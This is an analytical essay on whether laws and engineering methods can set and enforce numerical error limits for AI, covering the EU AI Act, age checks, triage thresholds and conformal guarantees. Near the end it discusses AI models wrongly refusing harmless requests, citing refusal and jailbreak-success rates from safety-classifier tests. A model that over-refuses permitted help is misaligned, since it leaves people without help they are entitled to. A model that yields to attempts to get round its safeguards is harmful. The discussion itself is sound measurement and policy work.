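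Some legal scholars want the Act's standard of acceptable risk to be read less strictly. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it through proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, which discusses the draft, favoured a test of reasonableness. Either reading would give a provider a reason to stop reducing one risk at ever greater expense, but the provider still wouldn't know in advance whether a 2% error rate was low enough.

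### Who supplies the figure

The provider is the first to decide what risk is acceptable. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the provider reduces the risks, assesses what remains, and may not sell the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. In most cases, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the provider also assesses its own compliance, although some systems need an outside body to check them. Authorities can disagree later and impose fines of up to €15 million.

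European standards are supposed to reduce this guesswork, so they are the natural place to look for the missing figures. At the Commission's request, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical documents called harmonised standards. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as meeting the corresponding legal duty unless someone shows otherwise.

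Providers will probably find few numerical thresholds in the standards. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, wrote in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* in 2024 that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The JRC wanted standards to ensure instead that the provider's own choices are "demonstrably appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expect mostly procedural rules, because scientists haven't agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses and standards committees usually avoid hard value judgements.

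The draft standard on bias also leaves companies considerable discretion. According to StandICT.eu's summary, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a provider and deployer specified nothing about second-language claimants, they might therefore not regard a large gap for that group as unwanted.

The standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The standards on risk management, bias and the testing of computer vision are still in draft, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

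To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on it goes well. They will deal with comments from that consultation in the next version, so an objection to a first edition may not change it. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the European Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her inquiry began with a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Commission's reply. Outsiders have good reason to care about access, because providers will have to make any value judgements the committees decline to make.

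### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, its provider can generally keep selling copies without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A company that launched a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without ever setting a maximum error rate.

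The same regulation made bias easier to measure. Comparing error rates by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law restricts the use of that data, as it does data on health, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends the permission to operators of these systems, and to providers and operators of other AI systems, where the use is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

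The new permission does not require organisations to look for bias. Organisations that use it must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first. This protects people's privacy, but an agency that promised an annual audit of each group might have to collect the same information again every year.

### How courts weigh error

American courts have weighed error rates for decades without setting a maximum. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court said that judges should consider how much the person stands to lose, the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" under the existing procedure, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. One can read this as a calculation:

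require the safeguard if loss to the person × reduction in the chance of error > cost of the safeguard

If the benefits agency stopped a payment at every flag, 85% of the people affected at its low threshold would be honest. Suppose that having a caseworker read each file first cost £40 per file and cut that share to 10%, and that a wrongful stoppage did £1,000 of harm. Each reading would then prevent £750 of expected harm, so the agency would clearly have to read the files.

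Judges rarely do this calculation, and Eldridge's case shows one reason it is difficult. The parties offered reversal rates between 3.3% and 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those that people had appealed. The Court remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness, and ruled for the government, partly because Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards. The agency's lawyers could similarly give its error rate as 85% of the people it flags or 5% of honest claimants. A statute that set a number would therefore also have to specify which group the percentage refers to.

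In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges should ordinarily consider the technique's "known or potential rate of error", but the Court didn't say how high a rate was too high. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama estimated that false matches in fingerprint comparison could be as frequent as one in 306 based on one study, and one in 18 based on another. Courts continued to admit fingerprint evidence. Asking about error rates still does some good, because a party has to give an answer that its opponent can challenge.

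When a party presents a machine's output without an expert, there may be nobody to question about it. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to such output, except when it comes from simple scientific instruments. The proposal contains no maximum error rate either. The judiciary's rule-makers published it for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It is not in force, and under their usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

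In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can take error rates into account. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group had a potential defect, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

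Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A legal limit on errors would therefore help injured people as well as regulators. Someone hurt by a system that exceeded the limit wouldn't have to argue about what safety to expect. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate a claimant merely for a wrongly stopped payment.

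### A worked example: online age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites that allow pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, but does not state an acceptable error rate. Ofcom, the regulator, published guidance in January 2025 saying that a method should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It decided against numerical thresholds for the time being, but said it might introduce them as testing methods and independent evidence improved.

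Australia's rule focuses more on what platforms do than on the results they achieve. Since December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator's guidance does not prescribe a particular technology or an error rate.

One common method estimates a person's age from a photo of their face. In May 2024 the US standards institute NIST published a test of six such programs. On one large set of photos, the best was wrong by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs may well do better, so the table also covers an imaginary one with an average error of 1.5 years. The table is based on the assumptions that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age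 and that people are halfway between birthdays. A site lets in anyone whose estimated age reaches the cut-off and asks everyone else for another form of proof.

| Cut-off for a site restricted to adults | 17-year-olds let in, 3.1-year error | 22-year-olds asked for more proof, 3.1-year error | 17-year-olds let in, 1.5-year error | 22-year-olds asked for more proof, 1.5-year error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
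| 18 | 45% | 12% | 40% | 1% |
| 21 | 18% | 35% | 3% | 21% |
| 25 | 3% | 74% | Under 0.01% | 91% |

With the less accurate program, a site has to set the cut-off at 25 to let in only 3% of 17-year-olds, and three-quarters of 22-year-olds then need a passport or credit card to get in. The more accurate program achieves the same 3% with a cut-off of 21 and inconveniences far fewer adults. But with a cut-off of 18, even the more accurate program lets in 40% of 17-year-olds. The phrase "highly effective" surely rules that out, but it leaves open whether a site may let in 3% of 17-year-olds or almost none, and how many adults it may turn away or burden.

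A minimum age of 16 is harder to enforce this way, because a platform can't demand further proof from everyone who looks under 20 when many 16-year-olds have no suitable document. With the better program and a cut-off of 16, about 40% of 15-year-olds would get in and about 40% of 16-year-olds would fail the check. By January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts, according to the government. That count doesn't show how many children remained or how many people over 16 lost their accounts, and both figures are needed to judge whether the steps were reasonable.

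### The case for a number

Supporters of putting a number in the law think it would let buyers compare products. If Ofcom required age checks to let in at most 5% of 17-year-olds, a small website could ask every supplier for the same test result. At present, one supplier can advertise the average error of its age estimates in years while another advertises the share of children it catches, and both can call their products highly effective.

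They also think the choice belongs to the public. Under the AI Act, a company that profits from selling the system first judges whether its risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority publish the permitted failure probability before testing begins, which would move that judgement to a body that voters can influence. Legislators can choose badly, but people can see what they chose and campaign to change it.

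A number also makes a breach easier to prove. A regulator needs only an audit to show that a system's error rate exceeded 3%. If the law instead requires "appropriate" accuracy, the regulator must persuade a court that the system fell short given its purpose, the state of the art and the tolerable risk, and the company knows more about all three.

EU law already sets numerical limits for one kind of automated risk scoring. Payment rules normally require two proofs of identity for an online card payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment company may skip this step when its software rates a transaction as low risk, but only if the company's fraud rate stays within a limit. The limit is 0.13% of the value of payments for transactions up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. A company that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption.

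These figures address several common objections. The limit becomes stricter as the stakes rise, the rules define the denominator, and the penalty applies without a debate over what is reasonable. But payments are an unusually favourable case, because customers notice and report missing money, so companies know how often they missed a fraud. The rules also limit only missed fraud, so a company can meet them by blocking many honest customers. They rely on competition to discourage this.

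### Where numbers go wrong

Opponents reply that most uses of AI aren't like card payments. "High-risk" covers exam marking, recruitment, border control and medical scanners, and no single error rate would suit them all. Even within one use, the tolerable rate depends on what happens when the system flags a case. A legislature would have to set hundreds of figures and keep revising them. This is a strong argument against a single number for all AI, but a much weaker one against a number for a narrow, repeated decision such as whether a website visitor is an adult.

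Operators may also learn to meet the number without reducing the harm. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. An operator of an AI system could meet a limit less openly by changing the population it measures. If the benefits agency added 100,000 simple renewals from honest people, and the system flagged none of them, its false positive rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, although it would still wrongly flag the same 4,950 people. A rule can guard against this by fixing the population and capping the number of errors, but only if regulators anticipate the tactic.

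A limit can also become a target. If the law permits a system to wrongly flag 3% of people, a company whose system wrongly flags 1% may see no reason to improve it, or may let it get worse. British safety regulation addresses this by setting a fixed limit and also requiring companies to keep reducing risk below it. The AI Act's references to feasibility and the state of the art could have the same effect if the law also stated a number. A law can use both general wording and a number, and each makes up for a weakness in the other.

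A more immediate problem is the lack of data, which means a regulator that set a figure today would often be guessing. Too strict a limit could ban every existing product, including some that do better than the staff they would replace, and too loose a limit would give poor systems official approval. This makes Ofcom's caution about age checks defensible. But regulators will still lack data in ten years if the law never requires operators to measure their errors, so this objection supports delay only if someone collects the data in the meantime.

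### Publishing the figure first

The AI Act requires providers to produce most of what such a collection would need. They must set their pass marks in advance and record expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups the system is meant for, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. But the group figures go into technical documentation, which authorities can inspect but the public generally can't. The operator receives the declared accuracy with the instructions. Being affected by the system doesn't give a claimant or a rejected applicant the right to see either document.

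A modest reform would require providers and operators to publish the error limit before a system goes into use, and then the measured rates of both kinds of error for each group, with the number of cases behind each rate. Readers could then see if one agency tolerates five times as many wrong flags as another. New York City's published audits of hiring tools are a limited example, since they cover only selection rates.

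Publication alone works best where people can act on the figures, as a hospital can by buying a different scanner. Someone on benefits can't choose a different agency. For decisions that people can't avoid, the regulator could add a default limit that an operator may exceed only if it publishes its reasons and the regulator accepts them. The American four-fifths rule works somewhat like this, because a hiring tool that fails it is examined more closely but isn't automatically illegal.

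Galisai (2026) proposes dividing the work by sector. General standards would specify the process and the evidence every provider must produce, and separate profiles for fields such as medicine or recruitment would set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. This seems the most practical way to set legal numbers in Europe, because people who know the consequences of a missed tumour or a rejected application could propose each figure. But if the committee writing a sector's profile consists mainly of companies that sell to that sector, patients and applicants would have as little say as they have now, so a public authority should approve the figure and publish its reasons.

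A regulator could test whether a fixed limit reduces real errors, as supporters expect, or mainly improves the reported ones, as opponents expect. Ofcom could randomly divide similar websites into three groups. The first would continue under the present guidance, the second would publish its error rates, and the third would both publish its error rates and have to meet a fixed limit. Volunteers aged 17 and 22 would then try to get in without the sites knowing who they were. With 300 attempts at each age on a site, a true error rate of 5% would usually produce a measured rate between about 2.5% and 7.5%. Pooling results across sites would give a much more precise comparison between the groups.

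If sites with a fixed limit let in fewer 17-year-olds than sites that only published their rates, and didn't turn away many more adults, that would be a good case for putting the limit into law. If publishing the rates worked just as well, a legal limit would add little. If the sites' own figures improved but the volunteers got in as often as before, the opponents would be right about gaming, and the regulator would do better to spend its money on unannounced tests.

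## Can a model be built to meet the limit and keep to it in use?

After a law, contract or vote sets a limit, engineers have to build a system that meets it, and the operator has to keep the system within that limit. Several methods come with mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee depends on assumptions about the data that often fail once people start using the system.

### A requirement for hospital triage

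Suppose a hospital's emergency department sees 50,000 adults a year, of whom 2,000 need a doctor within ten minutes. A model reads each patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes, scores the urgency and flags anyone above a threshold. A miss could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, while a false alarm takes a doctor away from other patients. After talking to staff and patients, the hospital agrees on this:

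> Triage misses at most 5% of urgent patients, and at most 7% in each listed age, sex and language group. Miss rates in any two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points. At most 20% of non-urgent patients receive a flag. A yearly audit must show with 95% confidence that triage meets each limit. Two doctors who have not seen the model's score decide from the arrival record who was urgent. The model is for adults whose vital signs a nurse has measured in the past 15 minutes. If a measurement is missing or the model abstains, a nurse assesses the patient without the model. At most 10% of patients may be assessed this way, and they count towards every limit. If an audit fails, the hospital returns to nurse triage.

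Compliance is hardest to prove for the limit on the gap in miss rates between groups. If two groups both had a true miss rate of 3%, an auditor would need about 550 urgent patients from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap was under 3 points. A language group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients has only about 200 urgent patients a year. The hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same model, or audit that group over a longer period.

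### Setting the threshold from past patients

The cheapest way to meet a limit is to leave the model alone and move its threshold. The hospital could take 500 past urgent patients whose records the developer had not used in training, rank them by score, and put the threshold where 5% of them, or 25, fall below it. But those 500 are only a sample, and the true miss rate at that threshold would be above 5% more than half the time. Stricter rules allow fewer misses in the sample:

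| Rule for choosing the threshold | Misses allowed among 500 | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sample miss rate of at most 5% | 25 | 55% |
| Conformal risk control | 24 | 47% |
| 95% confidence | 16 | 3% |

Conformal risk control is a recent method that works with any trained model. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard rule, which for misses amounts to choosing the highest threshold at which

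(misses in the sample + 1) ÷ (sample size + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next patient as a miss, the worst case. The rule guarantees that the chance of missing the next urgent patient is at most 5%, averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. It doesn't guarantee this for any single sample, so although a hospital's true miss rate would usually be close to 5%, nearly half of the hospitals that followed the rule would end up slightly above it.

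The stricter rule in the last row gives the assurance specified in the triage requirement. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies the same idea to fire-detection cameras. It describes a version by Tong and colleagues that picks the threshold from the ranked scores of one class of cases. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares the two types of guarantee and concludes that neither is always better. A high-confidence guarantee protects against an unlucky sample but is more conservative, which here means more false alarms.

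Both rules assume that past and future patients are exchangeable, meaning that the next urgent patient is like a random draw from the same pool as the past ones. They also need enough patients from every group. If the sample contained only 50 urgent patients from a language group, the hospital would need a threshold that missed none of them to be 95% confident of meeting that group's 7% cap. A threshold that low might flag half the waiting room, in which case the hospital would need a better model.

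### Training under constraints

Developers can make a model miss fewer urgent patients by weighting errors in training, for example by counting each miss as heavily as 20 false alarms. This shifts the balance between misses and false alarms but doesn't guarantee a particular rate of either, so developers have to try different weights and test each result. Amsterdam's welfare team reweighted its training cases and nearly closed one gap, but a new bias appeared in the pilot.

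Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, automate the search for weights. Their method looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that meet the stated limits, by working with the sum

error rate + Σ λ × (measured rate − allowed rate)

where each limit has its own λ, a price for breaking it. The algorithm trains a model, checks which limits it breaks, raises the prices of those limits and trains again. The prices become weights on individual cases. If the triage model missed too many second-language patients, a miss in that group would cost more in the next round. The final system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each decision.

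The guarantee is that, with high probability, the system exceeds each limit by no more than a small margin. Part of this margin comes from stopping the search early and part from sampling error. The sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, so it is about ten times larger for a group with 100 cases than for one with 10,000. A limit is often least certain for the people it is meant to protect, because they often have fewer training cases. The guarantee also assumes that the training cases are a fair sample of future ones.

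Agarwal and colleagues compared the method with others on four datasets, including the Broward County reoffending records. Most of the methods removed much of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. Setting a separate threshold for each group after training left no detectable gap, but it sometimes reduced accuracy more, and the operator had to know each person's group to make a decision. The new method needs that information only in training. However, it chooses randomly between models, which would be awkward in a hospital because two patients with identical symptoms could get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that produces a single model, which may be less accurate or break the limits slightly.

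### Algorithms that can return nothing

Constrained training always produces a model, even if the data are too thin to show that it meets the limits. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that can decline to. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user states each limit and the largest acceptable chance, δ, of getting a model that breaks it. The algorithm must then satisfy

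Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. For triage, g could be the miss rate minus 5%, with δ also set at 5%. The algorithm splits the data in two, uses one part to find a promising model and the other to test it. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the model meets every limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between the sexes within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. In a second test with five definitions of fairness, the Seldonian versions reliably enforced all five, while Fairlearn, the software based on Agarwal and colleagues' method, broke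 at least one.

They also tested algorithms that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a change, and it found improvements after one to five months of simulated data.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad model, not what share of the returned models are bad. If a company ran the procedure on 100 datasets and no candidate met the limit, about five could still pass the test, and all five would be bad. As with the other methods, the data must resemble the cases the model will be used on. The guarantee also covers only the harms that the user thought to specify.

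*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm could satisfy the condition by never returning a model. A good algorithm should therefore also find an acceptable model, if one exists, once it has enough data. "No Solution Found" would still be useful to the hospital, which would know to keep its nurses on triage while it collected more records. But a Seldonian algorithm has to train the model itself, so a hospital that buys a finished model can't use this method and would have to rely on the threshold.

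Developers can also combine training with threshold rules. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) takes the later threshold step into account when training software that outlines tumours in images. This kept the guarantee on missed tumour area and cut false positives by 23 to 42% on average, depending on the limit. The result is valuable because most of the other methods reduce one type of error by increasing the other, but it comes from one medical task.

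### Passing hard cases to a person

Abstention lets a model meet a stricter limit on the cases it does decide. Guaranteeing that limit is hard, because demanding more confidence doesn't always lower the error rate. Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets five wrong. If a higher confidence requirement removes 20 right answers and no wrong ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. The standard conformal guarantee can fail badly in such cases, since it applies only to error rates that never rise as the confidence requirement becomes stricter.

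Angelopoulos proved a guarantee that covers abstention. If the sample contains n cases and the target error rate is α, then

accuracy on answered cases ≥ 1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1)

K measures how unstable the threshold is. It is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed from the sample, and E[K] is the average of K. With 500 cases, a 5% error target and an average K of 3, the guaranteed accuracy is 93.9% instead of 95%. In practice the developer has to estimate E[K] by resampling, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

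*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a more general result, under which the model can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with √(log m ÷ n), where m is the number of settings tried and n is the number of cases. For 100 settings and 500 cases, that expression is about 0.1, twice the hospital's limit, so the hospital would need far more data for the result to be useful.

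None of these guarantees covers the cases that the model leaves to nurses. Suppose it abstains on 200 of the 2,000 urgent patients and misses 4% of the other 1,800, or 72. If nurses miss 16% of the 200, the rate for chest pain in the Swedish survey, that adds 32 misses. The total is 104, or 5.2%, so triage as a whole exceeds the limit even though the model meets it. The nurses might miss more than 16%, since the model leaves them the hardest cases.

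### Using failures to revise the requirement

The methods so far assume that the requirement is right, whereas REAL, a framework that Bennaceur and colleagues published in June 2026, assumes that developers will have to correct it. It starts from a condition that requirements engineers have long used, which is that the assumptions about the world and the system's behaviour must together ensure that the requirement holds. In their simulated car, one assumption is that pedestrians are visible, the system's behaviour is to detect them and brake, and the requirement is that the car doesn't hit anyone. If the car hits someone in a scene that fits the assumptions, something has to change.

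The first version of the car consistently failed to detect children. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs. A larger detector was more accurate but took 28% longer per image, so at short distances the car still braked too late. In normal weather, retraining the original detector on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions from 100% to zero in the scenes where it had failed. Retraining it on 50 of its own failures made almost no difference. Another repair left the detector unchanged but made the car brake gently once the detector's confidence that it had found a pedestrian reached 30%, and fully when it was above 85%. With this change, the car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

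They then rewrote the requirement to state how far the car must be able to see, how quickly it must detect a pedestrian and how hard it must brake at each level of confidence. This is more useful than a bare instruction to avoid pedestrians, because a tester can check each part. But the evidence that the framework makes cars safer is weak. All the tests were run in a simulator, no real stakeholders took part, and two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 23%. The researchers also did not compare REAL with another way of working.

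The hospital could use the same process if an audit showed that the model was missing heart attacks in patients who reported nausea but no chest pain. It could retrain the model on such cases, have it abstain whenever a patient reported nausea, or add a heart tracing to the routine measurements. It could also raise the permitted miss rate, but if patients helped to set the 5% limit, developers who can't meet it should have to go back to the patients before changing it.

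### Why limits break in use

Clinics in Thailand used Google's eye-disease model in conditions its developers had not planned for. Emma Beede and colleagues studied 11 clinics there and reported in 2020 that the system had rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken for the photographs. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day. The system abstained as designed, but far too often, and the fallback was a burden on patients. A 10% cap on abstentions, like the triage model's, would have made this a clear failure.

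Populations also change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts. Even a change in the proportions of familiar groups can push the error rate over a limit. Suppose the triage system misses 4% of urgent patients under 75 and 7% of older ones. If older people make up a fifth of urgent patients, the overall rate is 4.6%. If a bad winter raises their share to half, the rate becomes 5.5%, although the model hasn't changed and both groups are still within their cap. Past patients are then no longer exchangeable with new ones, so the threshold guarantees no longer apply.

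A person who checks the model's output may not catch its errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

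Any calculation that relies on a second check depends on how often the checker catches the model's mistakes. If the triage model missed 5% of urgent patients and a nurse caught 84% of those misses, together they would miss only 0.8% of urgent patients. If the nurse instead accepted 80% of the model's mistakes, together they would miss 4%. Asking nurses to record their own judgement before they see the score should help them catch more mistakes, and the hospital could measure the effect by including wrong scores in training exercises.

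People may also lose the skill they would need if the model failed. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After they started using it, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and other researchers dispute that AI caused the fall.

In Bauer's theoretical model, the problem gets worse as AI improves, because rarer failures give staff fewer chances to practise. Assuming that AI in radiology fails 10% of the time, he calculates that doctors would have to work through 92% of cases themselves to keep their skill. That would remove much of the reason for having the AI, but the figure depends on his assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. More realistically, a hospital could have nurses triage a random tenth of patients without the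 AI, which would keep them in practice and provide a current human baseline.

### A model without a single context

Unlike a triage model, which does one job for one population, a general-purpose language model may both draft contracts and explain diagnoses, so there is no single population to sample and no single definition of an error. Even for legal research alone, it is hard to state one error rate. *From Process to Evidence* cites older studies in which general models got 58 to 82% of questions about case law wrong, and commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17 to 33% of the time.

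John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three newer systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law, which they had adapted from real ones by removing names and other identifying details. They counted the wrong verdicts to which a system had given a confidence of at least 9 out of 10:

| | Confidently wrong, of all 60 cases | Right, of 10 cases on recently changed law |
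|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 15.0% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 31.7% | 50% |

On the 20 cases about forming a contract, accuracy was between 80 and 100%. A firm that tested a tool only on settled law could therefore get a misleadingly good result. The differences in the last column are small, since each case is worth ten percentage points. The researchers told the systems to answer like a supreme court judge and always give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more certain than they would in normal use.

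*From Process to Evidence* proposes that users set an error limit for each task, and that shared tests show how a tool's measured error rate compares with that limit. James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York court, based the proposal on the court system's own rules and reports. Those documents tell lawyers to understand a tool's limitations, but the error rates they need for this mostly don't exist. The proposal leaves open how users should choose their limits.

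One way to start is to ask how easily someone can catch the error. A law firm could set its limit for fabricated citations in court filings at zero, because a lawyer can look up every citation before filing. Software can help with that check but can't yet replace the lawyer. In a test that Williams cites, the tool that found the most citation errors caught 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than wrong ones.

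A missing precedent is much harder to catch because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. The lawyer would have to repeat the research to find it. To enforce a limit on omissions, the firm would need to pick some matters at random and have a lawyer research them from scratch.

Practitioners already distinguish between tasks in this way. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to go through large volumes of evidence, less in legal research, and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. They also wanted a person to verify the output. This may offer less protection than expected, because many people may start checking properly only after a tool has misled them. Among 380 Indian law students surveyed by John and colleagues,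 those who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who never had.

Newer methods give statistical guarantees for generated text by checking individual claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters a model's claims about an image so that at least 83% of those it keeps are factual. The researchers tested each possible filter setting against a 10% limit on false claims, but a guarantee covering all the settings at once had to allow 17%. A filter like this can also meet its limit by deleting nearly everything, so *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries, controls omissions as well as hallucinations. Both guarantees hold only for documents like those in the calibration sample, so a hospital that calibrated *CARE* on discharge letters would have to recalibrate it for surgical notes.

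### Wrongly refusing and wrongly complying

General-purpose models also have to decide which requests to answer. If a refusal counts as a flag, refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and helping with a dangerous one is a false negative. A lawyer whose client is accused of making explosives may need a model to explain the forensic report, but a strict filter could block the request.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both error rates for filters meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. With the filters, 4.4% of simulated attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded, down from 86%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was small enough to be due to chance. If it was real, and 100 of every 10 million requests were dangerous attempts like those in the test, the filters would stop about 82 dangerous answers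 and refuse an additional 38,000 or so harmless requests, roughly 460 for each dangerous answer stopped.

Refusing some harmless questions in order to block harmful ones could easily be justified for weapons that could kill thousands of people. It would be absurd for tenancy law, where a wrong answer does far less harm and a refusal may leave a tenant with no help. A single refusal limit for the whole model would therefore be too loose for some subjects and too strict for others. Developers could instead set and publish two limits for each subject, one for answering when the model should refuse and one for refusing when it should answer. They would have to keep searching for new attacks, since a compliance rate measured on last year's attacks may not hold against people who have learned from them.

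### Evidence that a limit holds

The hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the model scores every patient but nobody sees the scores. This would measure its error rates on local patients without affecting their care. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the model, so the hospital should next use the model on randomly chosen shifts. It should then compare the share of urgent patients who waited too long on those shifts with the share on other shifts, whether the model or a nurse was at fault.

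Missed cases are as hard to find in triage as undetected fraud is for the benefits agency. If triage only just met its limits, 1,000 randomly chosen records of unflagged patients would contain two or three missed cases. Reviewers would find many more by checking every unflagged patient who died, went into intensive care or came back within three days. A random sample of the rest is still necessary, because some patients recover despite a dangerous wait.

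The hospital also needs separate checks for proving that the system meets the limit and for noticing when it no longer does. The hospital sees about 500 urgent patients a quarter, and 17 misses among them would be too many to prove a miss rate below 5%. A system with a true miss rate of 3% would fail that test about a third of the time. Over a year, the test would allow up to 83 misses among 2,000 urgent patients, and the same system would almost always pass, provided the auditors found every miss.

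A yearly audit alone could leave a serious fault undetected for up to a year, so the hospital also needs a quarterly alarm. It could suspend the model after 34 misses in a quarter, which would be strong evidence that the true miss rate was above 5%. If the rate had risen to 8%, the alarm would go off in the first quarter about 86% of the time. If it had risen only to 6%, the chance would be about 25%, and the hospital would probably have to rely on the yearly audit to detect the rise.

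This evidence applies to only one version of the model. The contract should therefore bar the supplier from changing the model without notice, and each new version should go through a silent trial before it replaces the old one.
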